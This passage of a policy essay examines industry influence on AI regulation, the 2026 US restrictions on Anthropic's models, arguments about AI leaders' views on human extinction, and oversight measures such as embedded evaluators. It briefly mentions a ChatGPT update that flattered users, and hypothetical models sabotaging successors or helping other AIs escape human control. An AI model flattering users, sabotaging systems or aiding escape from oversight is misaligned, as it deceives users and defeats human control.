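Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws. In it, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money and asked his advisers to draft a federal law. Tanglis and O'Grady call the order an attempt to bar states from regulating AI, though a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

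David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and an investor in the industry, championed the order. The companies had publicly asked for the policy, and Sacks, who had ties to them, helped deliver it, which is fairly good evidence of industry influence on the White House. But Sacks and Trump had both wanted light regulation anyway.

States continued to regulate frontier AI. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. In California, SB 1047 had been vetoed two years earlier, and SB 53 had lost its audit requirement one year earlier.

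Critics of regulation can reasonably complain that a patchwork of state laws is hard to follow, and a company with no opinion on extinction would complain too. Supporters of preemption mostly talked about competition with China and the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. Amodei's fears may have influenced his opposition to preemption, but most of the 99 senators had more ordinary reasons.

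### When the government stopped Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, which most of the industry would have welcomed.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

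Anthropic was lobbying more than ever before when it lost access to its own best products for almost three weeks, which is hard to explain if frontier developers control the government. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the export controls set off a scramble to negotiate. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments during the quarter, and their filing listed export controls among the subjects they lobbied on. The filing doesn't show how much of this was self-defence, because Anthropic had also long campaigned for tighter controls on AI chip exports.

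The models may have returned because those talks succeeded or because the government got what it wanted from the company, and an outside observer could not tell which.

Political hostility is a more plausible explanation than a rival's influence, since OpenAI's release was also hurt. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Pentagon since February over its refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and officials can impose them without any opinion on whether AI will kill everyone. Trump's administration had mostly dismissed that fear, yet it restrained a frontier developer more abruptly than any law that people who share the fear had passed.

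In early December 2026, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in one respect, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.
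- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

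Some of this matches what developers have asked for. Altman proposed licences in 2023, and in July 2026 Anthropic said governments should eventually be able to block dangerous releases. Stigler's account of capture is a reason to suspect the approval rule, but there is less reason to suspect the liability rule or the resident evaluators, which would be expensive for the largest developers too. The lack of preemption is a defeat for the companies that spent 2025 trying to get it.

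Fear of extinction probably played a part here. The September warnings had alarmed Congress, and a power to limit the growth of AI capabilities makes most sense to someone who fears where that growth leads. But the attack on Hugging Face and the unpopularity of AI companies gave Congress reasons to act that did not depend on any chief executive's beliefs.

### Requests and results

In this table, "strong" evidence means that a participant's account or an official record connects the request to the change. "Moderate" means that a specific request came before the change but there are other good explanations, and "weak" means that other explanations would account for the change without the request.

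| Rule | What companies wanted | Result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI: no automatic high-risk label | Granted, with new duties for foundation models | Moderate |
| EU AI Act, late 2023 | Mistral and Aleph Alpha: no binding rules for models | Lighter rules, but binding | Strong for the French and German positions, moderate for the final law |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Google and Microsoft: make checks for discrimination optional | Granted in the third draft | Moderate |
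| EU delay, 2026 | Trade groups: more time. Meta: a pause of the Act | More time for high-risk systems, no general pause | Weak to moderate |
| SB 1047 amendments, 2024 | Anthropic: no new agency, less punishment before harm | Largely granted | Strong |
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz: no bill | Granted | Moderate |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic: transparency rules. Others: no state law | Transparency rules passed | Moderate for the details |
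| Moratorium, 2025 | Large technology companies: no state AI laws for ten years | Defeated 99–1 | Strong evidence of failure |
| December 2025 order | OpenAI and investors: federal preemption | An order that could not cancel state laws | Moderate |
| Model releases, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI: freedom to release | Models withdrawn or limited, later restored | Weak for the return |

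## The case for treating the views as a governance concern

Commercial interest and ordinary politics explain most of what happened to the EU's AI Act and the American safety bills. Some critics still want governments to pay attention to what AI leaders believe about human survival, because a belief could do harm inside a company without ever reaching a legislature. Their argument runs roughly like this:

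1. A few people make decisions about AI that could affect everyone's survival.
2. Some of them weigh human survival differently from the public.
3. The existing checks on them do not ask about this.
4. When people have power over the lives of others, the public has good reason to guard against unusual views about what those lives are worth.
5. Governance should therefore take the views into account.

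The fourth premise, which critics usually leave unstated, is that leaders' views on human extinction should be subject to checks. The argument needs this premise because a lack of checks isn't always a problem. For example, nobody objects that existing checks don't cover leaders' taste in music. Two reasons to accept the premise are that the views could lead to harm and that nobody has consented to the risk.

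People who say that governance should "take the views into account" may want quite different things:

- Weak conclusion: leaders should disclose their views, and the public should debate them.
- Middle conclusion: the views justify stricter outside checks on what companies do.
- Strong conclusion: governments should bar people with such views from certain roles.

### How well the premises hold up

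Dario Amodei has more or less conceded the first premise. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that power had concentrated in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading them. Fortune also reports that when Anderson Cooper of CBS asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

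People disagree about whether technology leaders' decisions could kill everyone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, is "quite skeptical" of such forecasts. But the premise requires only a real possibility of this, and few people are certain that there is none.

The second premise is the weak one. Richard Sutton is clear enough in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, where he says "Biological extinction, that's not the point", because consciousness can go on "without meat humans". But Sutton doesn't run a frontier developer, and the evidence for Larry Page's view is second-hand. The premise is much easier to defend if weakened to the claim that some leaders *may* weigh survival differently. Checks often guard against possibilities, which is why auditors examine the accounts of honest companies too. The weaker premise can justify a check that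 applies to everyone, though it can't support an accusation against any particular person.

The third premise is mostly true. American officials report their investments on ethics forms. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, and the White House accord of September 2026 calls for audits of their internal controls. None of these measures covers leaders' views on what, if anything, would justify human extinction.

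Most rules for frontier AI still let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a lot depends on the views of the people making that decision. A defender of the present system could say that regulators don't need to know those views, because a rule can bind everyone equally, as a speed limit applies to reckless and careful drivers alike. This is a good reply wherever a strict limit exists.

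### Expected harm

A successionist leader could be dangerous, as the prospect of human extinction might not be a reason for them to stop. People who trust companies to police themselves often assume that it would be, because the leaders don't want to die either. The degree of danger depends on how highly the leader values AI successors, since mild sympathy for them would barely change how much risk the leader would accept.

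*Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) describes how a belief about the future can lead to action. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, uses "eschatology" to mean a person's beliefs, religious or not, about where things are headed and what that implies for the present. "Your eschatology shapes your ethics", Bucar writes in TIME, giving two politicians as examples. The democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani wants to build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller wants to recover a lost one through mass deportations. Both also tell people what they must do now.

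In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of Torres, Ozy Brennan doubts that beliefs predict conduct so well, citing research by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel which found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own philosophy outside the classroom. Brennan concedes that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and that the danger comes from this. But most of them stop well before acting on the alarming ones. They call this "getting off the crazy train". A leader's stated philosophy is therefore a reason to ask further questions, but a poor basis for assuming that the leader will act on its most alarming conclusions.

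Other critics think money already explains what the companies do, without reference to their leaders' beliefs. The AI Now Institute describes claims about human-level AI as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. In an open letter, the technologist Kris Shrishak and others told EU policymakers that technology executives' claims are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives". Some people in Silicon Valley say the same of Amodei's warnings, though he told CBS News that his concerns were genuine.

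The profit motive explains why companies build powerful AI, but successionist beliefs could still matter by removing a reason for restraint. Someone who wants only to be rich has a selfish reason to avoid human extinction, because they would have to be alive to enjoy the money. A successionist, who would be content for AI to replace humanity, may not have that reason. This remains a hypothetical concern, since nobody has documented an AI release that went ahead because of such beliefs.

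Successionists are few, but how much power they hold matters more than their number. Yoshua Bengio told CNBC that the people who would be happy for machines to replace humanity are "a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power", according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?*. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres worries much less about the efilists, a group of perhaps a few hundred who want to end all sentient life to end suffering, than about milder-sounding ideas that have Silicon Valley's backing.

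Some invented figures show how a small chance could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a successionist controls the release of a decisive model, and that this person's decisions would raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected loss is 830,000 lives. This is enough to justify some precautions, but the result deserves limited weight because almost any small, made-up probability gives an alarming answer when multiplied by eight billion. Philosophers call extreme cases of this "Pascal's mugging", and Brennan notes that they generally treat it as a paradox to solve rather than as advice.

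### Consent

The objection from consent holds even if the successionists are right. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, a chief executive could be correct that AI successors would have better lives than humans and still have no right to impose them on people who had not agreed.

Torres (2025) says that billionaires are trying to create a world run by posthumans "without our consent" and with "zero input from the rest of humanity", and calls this "profoundly coercive". The remarks come from *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, an interview with the journalist Doug Henwood that ZNetwork republished in full.

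In an academic paper, Torres is more careful about what would be wrong with extinction, and separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as one might separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone, including most people who would like humanity to end, agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks it would be better if there were no humans, but he accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people choose not to have children, and rejects a "killing-extinction".

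Torres also discusses contractualism, a moral theory on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has applied the theory to extinction and concludes that a principle allowing extinction would be acceptable if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now. A superintelligence that killed everybody would fail that condition.

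The consent objection therefore doesn't apply to everyone who would welcome successors. Sutton says that change should be voluntary, and he would meet the objection if he kept to this principle. But it does apply to people who dread extinction and still expose everyone else to a risk of it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes at length. The seriousness of his accusation doesn't depend on whether the executives at those companies care about humanity.

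If the concern is consent, a leader's opinion of AI successors matters mainly because the public needs to know it. The public can't agree to a project if its leaders hide what they hope it will lead to, just as patients can't give informed consent to an operation if the surgeon hides its purpose.

It is harder to say how eight billion people could consent. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians every day without asking each of them, and societies deal with this through traffic laws. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and there was "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this condition and describes a treaty that could delay the technology for decades. It is not obvious how anyone would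 measure public buy-in, or whether voters in the United States and China could give it on behalf of people in Kenya.

Delaying AI also affects people who haven't agreed to the delay. Marc Andreessen thinks that those who slow AI down share the blame for deaths it could have prevented. If he is right, people could die whichever choice a company makes. That is an argument for a public decision, since most of the people affected have no vote in the company's decisions.

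### Disclosure and debate

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy, argues that officials have been too embarrassed to discuss these beliefs. She says she saw no point in "debating kooks" until 2025. She changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power" and, in her view, are dismantling the institutions that keep other people safe and free. She thinks the silence of political and media elites discourages policy staff from raising the subject, because staff assume that people would be talking about it if it mattered.

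Her complaint about silence is a good argument for the weak conclusion. In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal made it easy for Altman to avoid discussing his old warning by suggesting that it might have been about jobs.

Maréchal is less convincing when she writes that the largest technology companies are "in thrall to an AI cult" that wants to replace democracy. Brennan's criticism of Torres applies here too. People who share some assumptions about the future can want opposite things, as Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky do, and someone can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become a posthuman. The word "cult" also gives executives a good reason to say less about their views.

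Public debate about the views depends on accurate quotation, and critics have often been careless with it. In an article for Tech Policy Press, for example, Torres printed Peter Thiel's whole exchange about human survival, including the "Yes", and his later remark about mind uploading, "I’d rather have my body". In a later interview with Torres, however, Henwood said that Thiel hadn't seemed to believe his own "yes", and Torres said that when Thiel hesitated he was "just channeling" the pro-extinctionist part of a wider worldview. Henwood also told Torres that Elon Musk had called humans a "biological bootloader", but left out Musk's qualification that this increasingly appeared to be the case. Solnit's essay has "they want to kill us" in its headline, but it opens with a warning from Coxon that describes people who fear that AI will kill us.

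These mistakes are a reason to demand full quotations rather than avoid the subject. But even a full quotation can mislead if the speaker and the audience define "human" differently. Torres's paper quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use the word for Homo sapiens and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". By that definition, AIs could kill every living person without causing human extinction, if the AIs counted as such descendants. Greaves and MacAskill could still call this a horrible catastrophe. A chief executive who promises to prevent "human extinction" should therefore say whether this means the survival of people now alive and their biological children.

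A law that made executives declare their philosophy would raise a human rights problem, and it would reward the ones who lied. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece because a lawyer had been obliged to reveal that he wasn't an Orthodox Christian when he took his professional oath. A government could more safely require a company to state whether it treats human survival as a condition on its plans, because that is company policy. Senators and journalists can ask executives about their personal views, and the executives can refuse to answer.

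Disclosure may also do less than its supporters hope. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on how AI companies justify their authority, argues that firms present private commercial power as a service to humanity. It argues that disclosing their commercial interests would not be enough, and that firms should have to defend them as interests in settings where other groups can contest them on equal terms. The same is true of grand beliefs about the future. A chief executive who announces a plan for the next stage of cosmic evolution may only seem more important unless others can challenge the plan.

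If successionists should have to explain themselves, so should people who expect AI to kill everyone. Their beliefs about how humanity ends can be just as influential. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected the same from overpopulation, pollution and nuclear winter. The essay identifies a common pattern in how such fears spread, but says each prediction deserves its own evaluation.

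Palladium's history is a good reason to ask frightened executives for their evidence, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Some of its examples turned out well partly because people heeded the warnings. Palladium reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner industry in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Any record of past extinction predictions would also show only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The weak conclusion still holds, since it requires both groups to explain themselves.

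### Stricter outside checks

Opponents of the middle conclusion can object that it judges policies by their sponsors' motives, which don't make a law better or worse. The objection is right about any proposal that outsiders can read and assess for themselves, such as SB 53.

Motives matter more when outsiders have to take somebody's word. If a company says that it has tested a model and that the remaining risk is acceptable, the public usually can't repeat the tests. Calling a risk acceptable is also a value judgement, and a leader who puts little value on human survival could sincerely accept a risk that most other people would find unacceptable. The public should therefore rely less on the company's word, and outside checks make that possible without finding out what anybody believes.

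*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) defends a demanding version of this, arguing that people who want to build human-level AI should have to show that the risks are manageable, and that opponents shouldn't have to prove the opposite. It adds that this is not a case for prohibition. The argument rests on doubt that general intelligence has been good for the long-term survival of the species that has it, not on anything about chief executives. The paper concludes that nobody should assume more general intelligence would be a benefit.

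Bengio reaches a similar position by comparing AI with medicine and aviation. Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* quotes him as saying in a 2023 interview that not just anybody is allowed to design a new drug or build a new plane. "You need to be trustworthy", he says, meaning able to show that you can do it safely. A drug company shows this with trial results, and regulators don't consider its directors' religious beliefs.

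None of the objections discussed so far defeats the middle conclusion, largely because it hardly depends on the second premise. Outside checks would be worth having even if no AI leader had ever heard of successionism, since greed, overconfidence and racing are dangerous enough. The beliefs add a reason to distrust one popular argument against checks, that leaders will be careful because they have as much to lose as anyone. The most serious objections to strict rules are different ones, such as that the rules may entrench the largest companies or slow down useful work.

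### Barring people from roles

Bengio has said that it should be a crime to create, or work towards, AI systems that "could overpower us and have their own self interest by design". He said this when Garrison Lovely asked him to define the crime, after an earlier answer that sounds more like a call to punish belief than any other remark in this debate. Asked about Page's reported views, Bengio had said that Sutton had made the same arguments and that they gave him "the creeps". He called it "playing dice with humanity's future" and said that it "should be criminalized", like human cloning. The introduction to the interview lists this as Bengio's view that Page's "aspirations" should be a crime.

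Bengio's ban would apply to an activity. A biologist in a country that bans human cloning can still argue for it, and breaks the law only by trying to do it. The words "by design" make intentions relevant, so a prosecutor would probably quote the defendant's speeches. Criminal law routinely works this way, because the same act can be a crime or an accident depending on its purpose. The drawback is that the ban would cover few of the dangers Bengio worries about, since a company that created such a system by mistake would not have broken it.

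The strong conclusion goes further, because it would exclude people solely for holding a view. Governments have a poor record with such tests. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government voided the decision in 2022, long after his death.

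Oppenheimer lost his position partly for being too cautious, and a test of beliefs about AI could easily exclude cautious people too. An administration that wanted to beat China might decide that people who feared extinction held the dangerous views. The second premise would allow this, because someone who would give up great benefits to avoid a small risk of extinction also weighs survival differently from most of the public. Such people can also support drastic measures. Brennan describes Yudkowsky's support for a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AI, including nuclear-armed ones. Torres considers this reckless, while Brennan thinks it is no different from how nuclear powers have reasoned since 1945.

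The small number of successionists only slightly weakens the argument from harm, but it is a much bigger problem for the strong conclusion. Suppose that 200 people hold senior posts at frontier developers and that 5% of them, or ten people, would accept human extinction, in line with the lower of Andrew Critch's guesses. An interview that detected 80% of these people and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag eight successionists and 19 other people. If everyone flagged lost their job, about seven in ten of the dismissals would be mistakes. These figures are optimistic, because a successionist who wanted to keep the job would lie.

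### How other offices treat belief

Societies already give power to people with unusual religious and moral beliefs, and have worked out when this is a problem. The US Constitution forbids religious tests for public office. In 1995 an abortion clinic asked the federal judge John Noonan to withdraw from its case because of his Catholic beliefs. He refused, and said that disqualifying him for those beliefs would amount to a religious test.

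Officials can be punished when they break the law by acting on their beliefs. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage on religious grounds. A judge jailed her for five days for defying a court order. She did not change her beliefs or lose her job, and her deputies issued the licences.

People who manage other people's money must often set their convictions aside. In 1984 an English judge ruled that pension trustees must put the members' interests before their own political and moral views, however sincere. The case concerned the mineworkers' pension fund, whose union trustees didn't want it to invest abroad or in industries that competed with coal. Company directors owe their duties mostly to shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down some of the defences that Craigslist's directors had adopted against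 eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the website's community-minded culture. A director who undervalued human survival but kept the share price up would face much less legal risk.

Anthropic's directors are a partial exception, since they must balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. Even this duty might include humanity's successors if "human" is defined as broadly as Greaves and MacAskill define it, although nothing suggests that any of the directors reads it that way.

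Doctors are a closer parallel because they deal with life and death. British doctors may refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in an abortion, but not when a woman's life depends on it. Their regulator expects them to tell patients about such an objection and about the patient's right to see another doctor. In 1990, the Supreme Court of California ruled on the case of John Moore, whose doctor had used his cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. The court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that could affect their medical judgement, whether "research or economic", so the duty isn't limited to financial interests.

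A chief executive who hoped that AI would succeed humanity would have an interest of this kind in what the company built. The duty to disclose it would come from making decisions for other people, so a retired engineer with the same hope would have no such duty. The comparison supports disclosure, but disclosure would protect people less here than in medicine, because a patient who dislikes a doctor's beliefs can find another doctor, while nobody can opt out of the effects of a superintelligence. This is a further argument for outside checks.

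The best precedent for the strong conclusion is jury selection in American death penalty cases. Courts ask potential jurors what they think of the death penalty. The Supreme Court doesn't allow them to exclude people merely for having general objections, but a 1985 ruling lets them exclude those whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their performance as jurors. So courts do sometimes ask people about their moral beliefs and turn them away because of the answer, but only from a role with a defined duty, and only if they couldn't carry it out. Even this practice has a drawback, because several studies have found that the jurors who remain are more likely to convict.

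By the same standard, a government could refuse to let someone approve or block AI releases on the public's behalf if that person said they would not put human survival first, but it could not exclude people for writing an essay in praise of digital minds. The objection about freedom of thought does not defeat this narrow version of the strong conclusion. The narrow version also treats both sides equally, since it would exclude an official so afraid of AI that they would block every release regardless of the evidence.

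Such screening would not reach the people who worry Torres and Maréchal most. The US Air Force screens the officers who would launch its nuclear missiles. In 1973 one of them, Harold Hering, asked during training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Nobody screens the president in the same way. A frontier developer could likewise question its engineers about human survival, but at SpaceX, which owns xAI, Musk holds enough votes that nobody else can remove him.

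## Safeguards at each step

Checks on what companies and officials do can apply even to a founder whom nobody can fire, and they work the same way whatever the founder believes.

### Rules and duties inside a company

When a company publishes the aims it trains its models to follow, outsiders can check the models' behavior against them. OpenAI's public Model Spec told its models not to be sycophantic. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT praise almost anything its users wrote, people could see that it broke the company's own rule, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Flattery is easy to notice, but a model's willingness to help other AIs escape human control might never show up in ordinary conversations. A company can also rewrite its published aims whenever it likes.

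Directors' legal duties can restrain the people who run AI companies. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general insisted that its directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The attorney general can enforce this in court, but would first have to find out about a bad decision. Most public benefit corporations face a weaker check. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, so the people whose lives are at risk usually can't. A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it, CNBC reported in 2025.

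Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a warning. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised it. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. It covers mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has less protection. A law also cannot stop other employers in a small industry from quietly declining to hire someone who spoke up.

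### Evaluators inside the building

Outside testers used to see most models only in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model might sabotage its successor while only company staff were using it, and the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any final test. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day.

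METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has since placed six people at Anthropic. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

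In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups have narrower access than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but is glad that it did this much without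 being forced to.

| Arrangement | Access | What the evaluators can't publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material in categories set in advance, as judged by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records and pre-approved staff | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
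| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The last restriction is the most worrying, because release-time tests miss models used only inside the company. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models. Apollo's restriction is easier to defend, since one engineer's account may be wrong. Still, the public might learn of an employee's warning only through a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement.

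METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers learned METR's conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers, which is a good reason for secrecy in a dangerous race but also a convenient one for a company with competitors.

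They may wonder whether METR deserves that trust. METR is funded by donations and discloses its conflicts of interest, but AI companies also give it access and computing credits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay predates the October terms, but a company can still decline to renew a private agreement with an evaluator it dislikes.

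Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the state, but they can still become too friendly with it. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with a developer for years could easily become too deferential too. Moving them between companies would help, as would having a public body choose and pay them. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

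### Contact between companies and officials

In Canada, registered lobbyists must file monthly reports of the conversations they have arranged with senior officials, including the officials' names and the subject. American quarterly reports reveal far less. The Canadian reports let the public check whether a minister who changed course on AI had just met one company several times. However, they omit chance conversations and give little detail about what anybody asked for.

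Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Another had been to dinners that went right up to the limits on gifts, which disclosure might discourage. The interviewees suggested few remedies for influence through status and friendship beyond recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and warning them about such influence.

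Conflict-of-interest rules work only if the people reviewing an appointment understand the industry. Wei and colleagues report that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to review appointments well, and suggest giving the offices money and training. Waivers also weaken the rules, as the case of David Sacks showed.

Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave for industry. Senior American officials generally may not lobby their old department for a year, but they can advise colleagues who lobby it. Canada bans its former senior officials from lobbying for five years. The British committee that told Rishi Sunak not to lobby for Microsoft and Anthropic had no power to enforce its advice, and the government abolished it that same month. Long bans may deter specialists from joining the government if they can't return to industry afterwards. Wei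 and colleagues also propose better pay and working conditions in public jobs, so that fewer people want to leave.

The strictest model is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which came into force in 2005. It obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to hold those meetings in the open, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. In the Philippines, a 2010 order from the health department and the civil service commission made this advice binding on all government staff. More than 180 parties have joined the treaty, though the United States has signed but not ratified it.

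Studies of the article's effect are discouraging. Gary Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that most countries had adopted few of the recommended measures. In the 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaigners publish, scores worsened in 43 of 90 countries and improved in 29. Companies also turn to officials who aren't watching for them. The European Ombudsman complained in 2015 that only the European Commission's health department published its meetings with tobacco lobbyists. The article's effect is harder to judge where governments do apply it, because those governments tend to be keen on tobacco control anyway.

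A ban on contact with the industry would work badly for AI, because regulators need developers to explain what their unreleased models did in testing. The tobacco guidelines are based on the premise that the industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled, and a health ministry doesn't need a cigarette company to explain how smoking kills. Frontier AI developers also want different laws from one another, so one company can sometimes correct another's account.

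Parts of the tobacco model would still work. Officials could take technical evidence from companies in writing or on the record, refuse gifts and joint projects, and keep the staff who gather the evidence separate from those who decide on the rule. These safeguards should cover the whole government, as the Philippine order does. Otherwise, a frontier developer that couldn't get private talks with the technology ministry would take its case to the trade ministry or the president.

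### Knowledge that doesn't come from the companies

Regulators who can test a model themselves depend less on what its maker tells them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of Sunak's taskforce, has hired researchers from frontier developers and advertised salaries of up to £145,000, unusually high for the civil service. It tests some models before release. But it has relied on the companies' cooperation for access, and its staff are most likely to work for those companies next.

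Wei and colleagues call for public computing facilities and for research money that doesn't come from industry. It is hard to keep public computing separate from industry support. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource, launched in 2024, gives academics free computing power, but Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of support for it and Microsoft $20 million. Britain's publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 advanced chips, whereas xAI's first large data centre had about 200,000 in 2025. Researchers can study many safety problems on Isambard-AI, but they can't repeat a frontier developer's largest training run on it, so to study models of that scale they need access to the companies' own.

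Regulation can also help governments identify and study AI risks before deciding on stricter limits, and Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals for this purpose. They found substantial room for more such policies in Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Mandatory reports would also make it riskier for a company to leave out a bad result.

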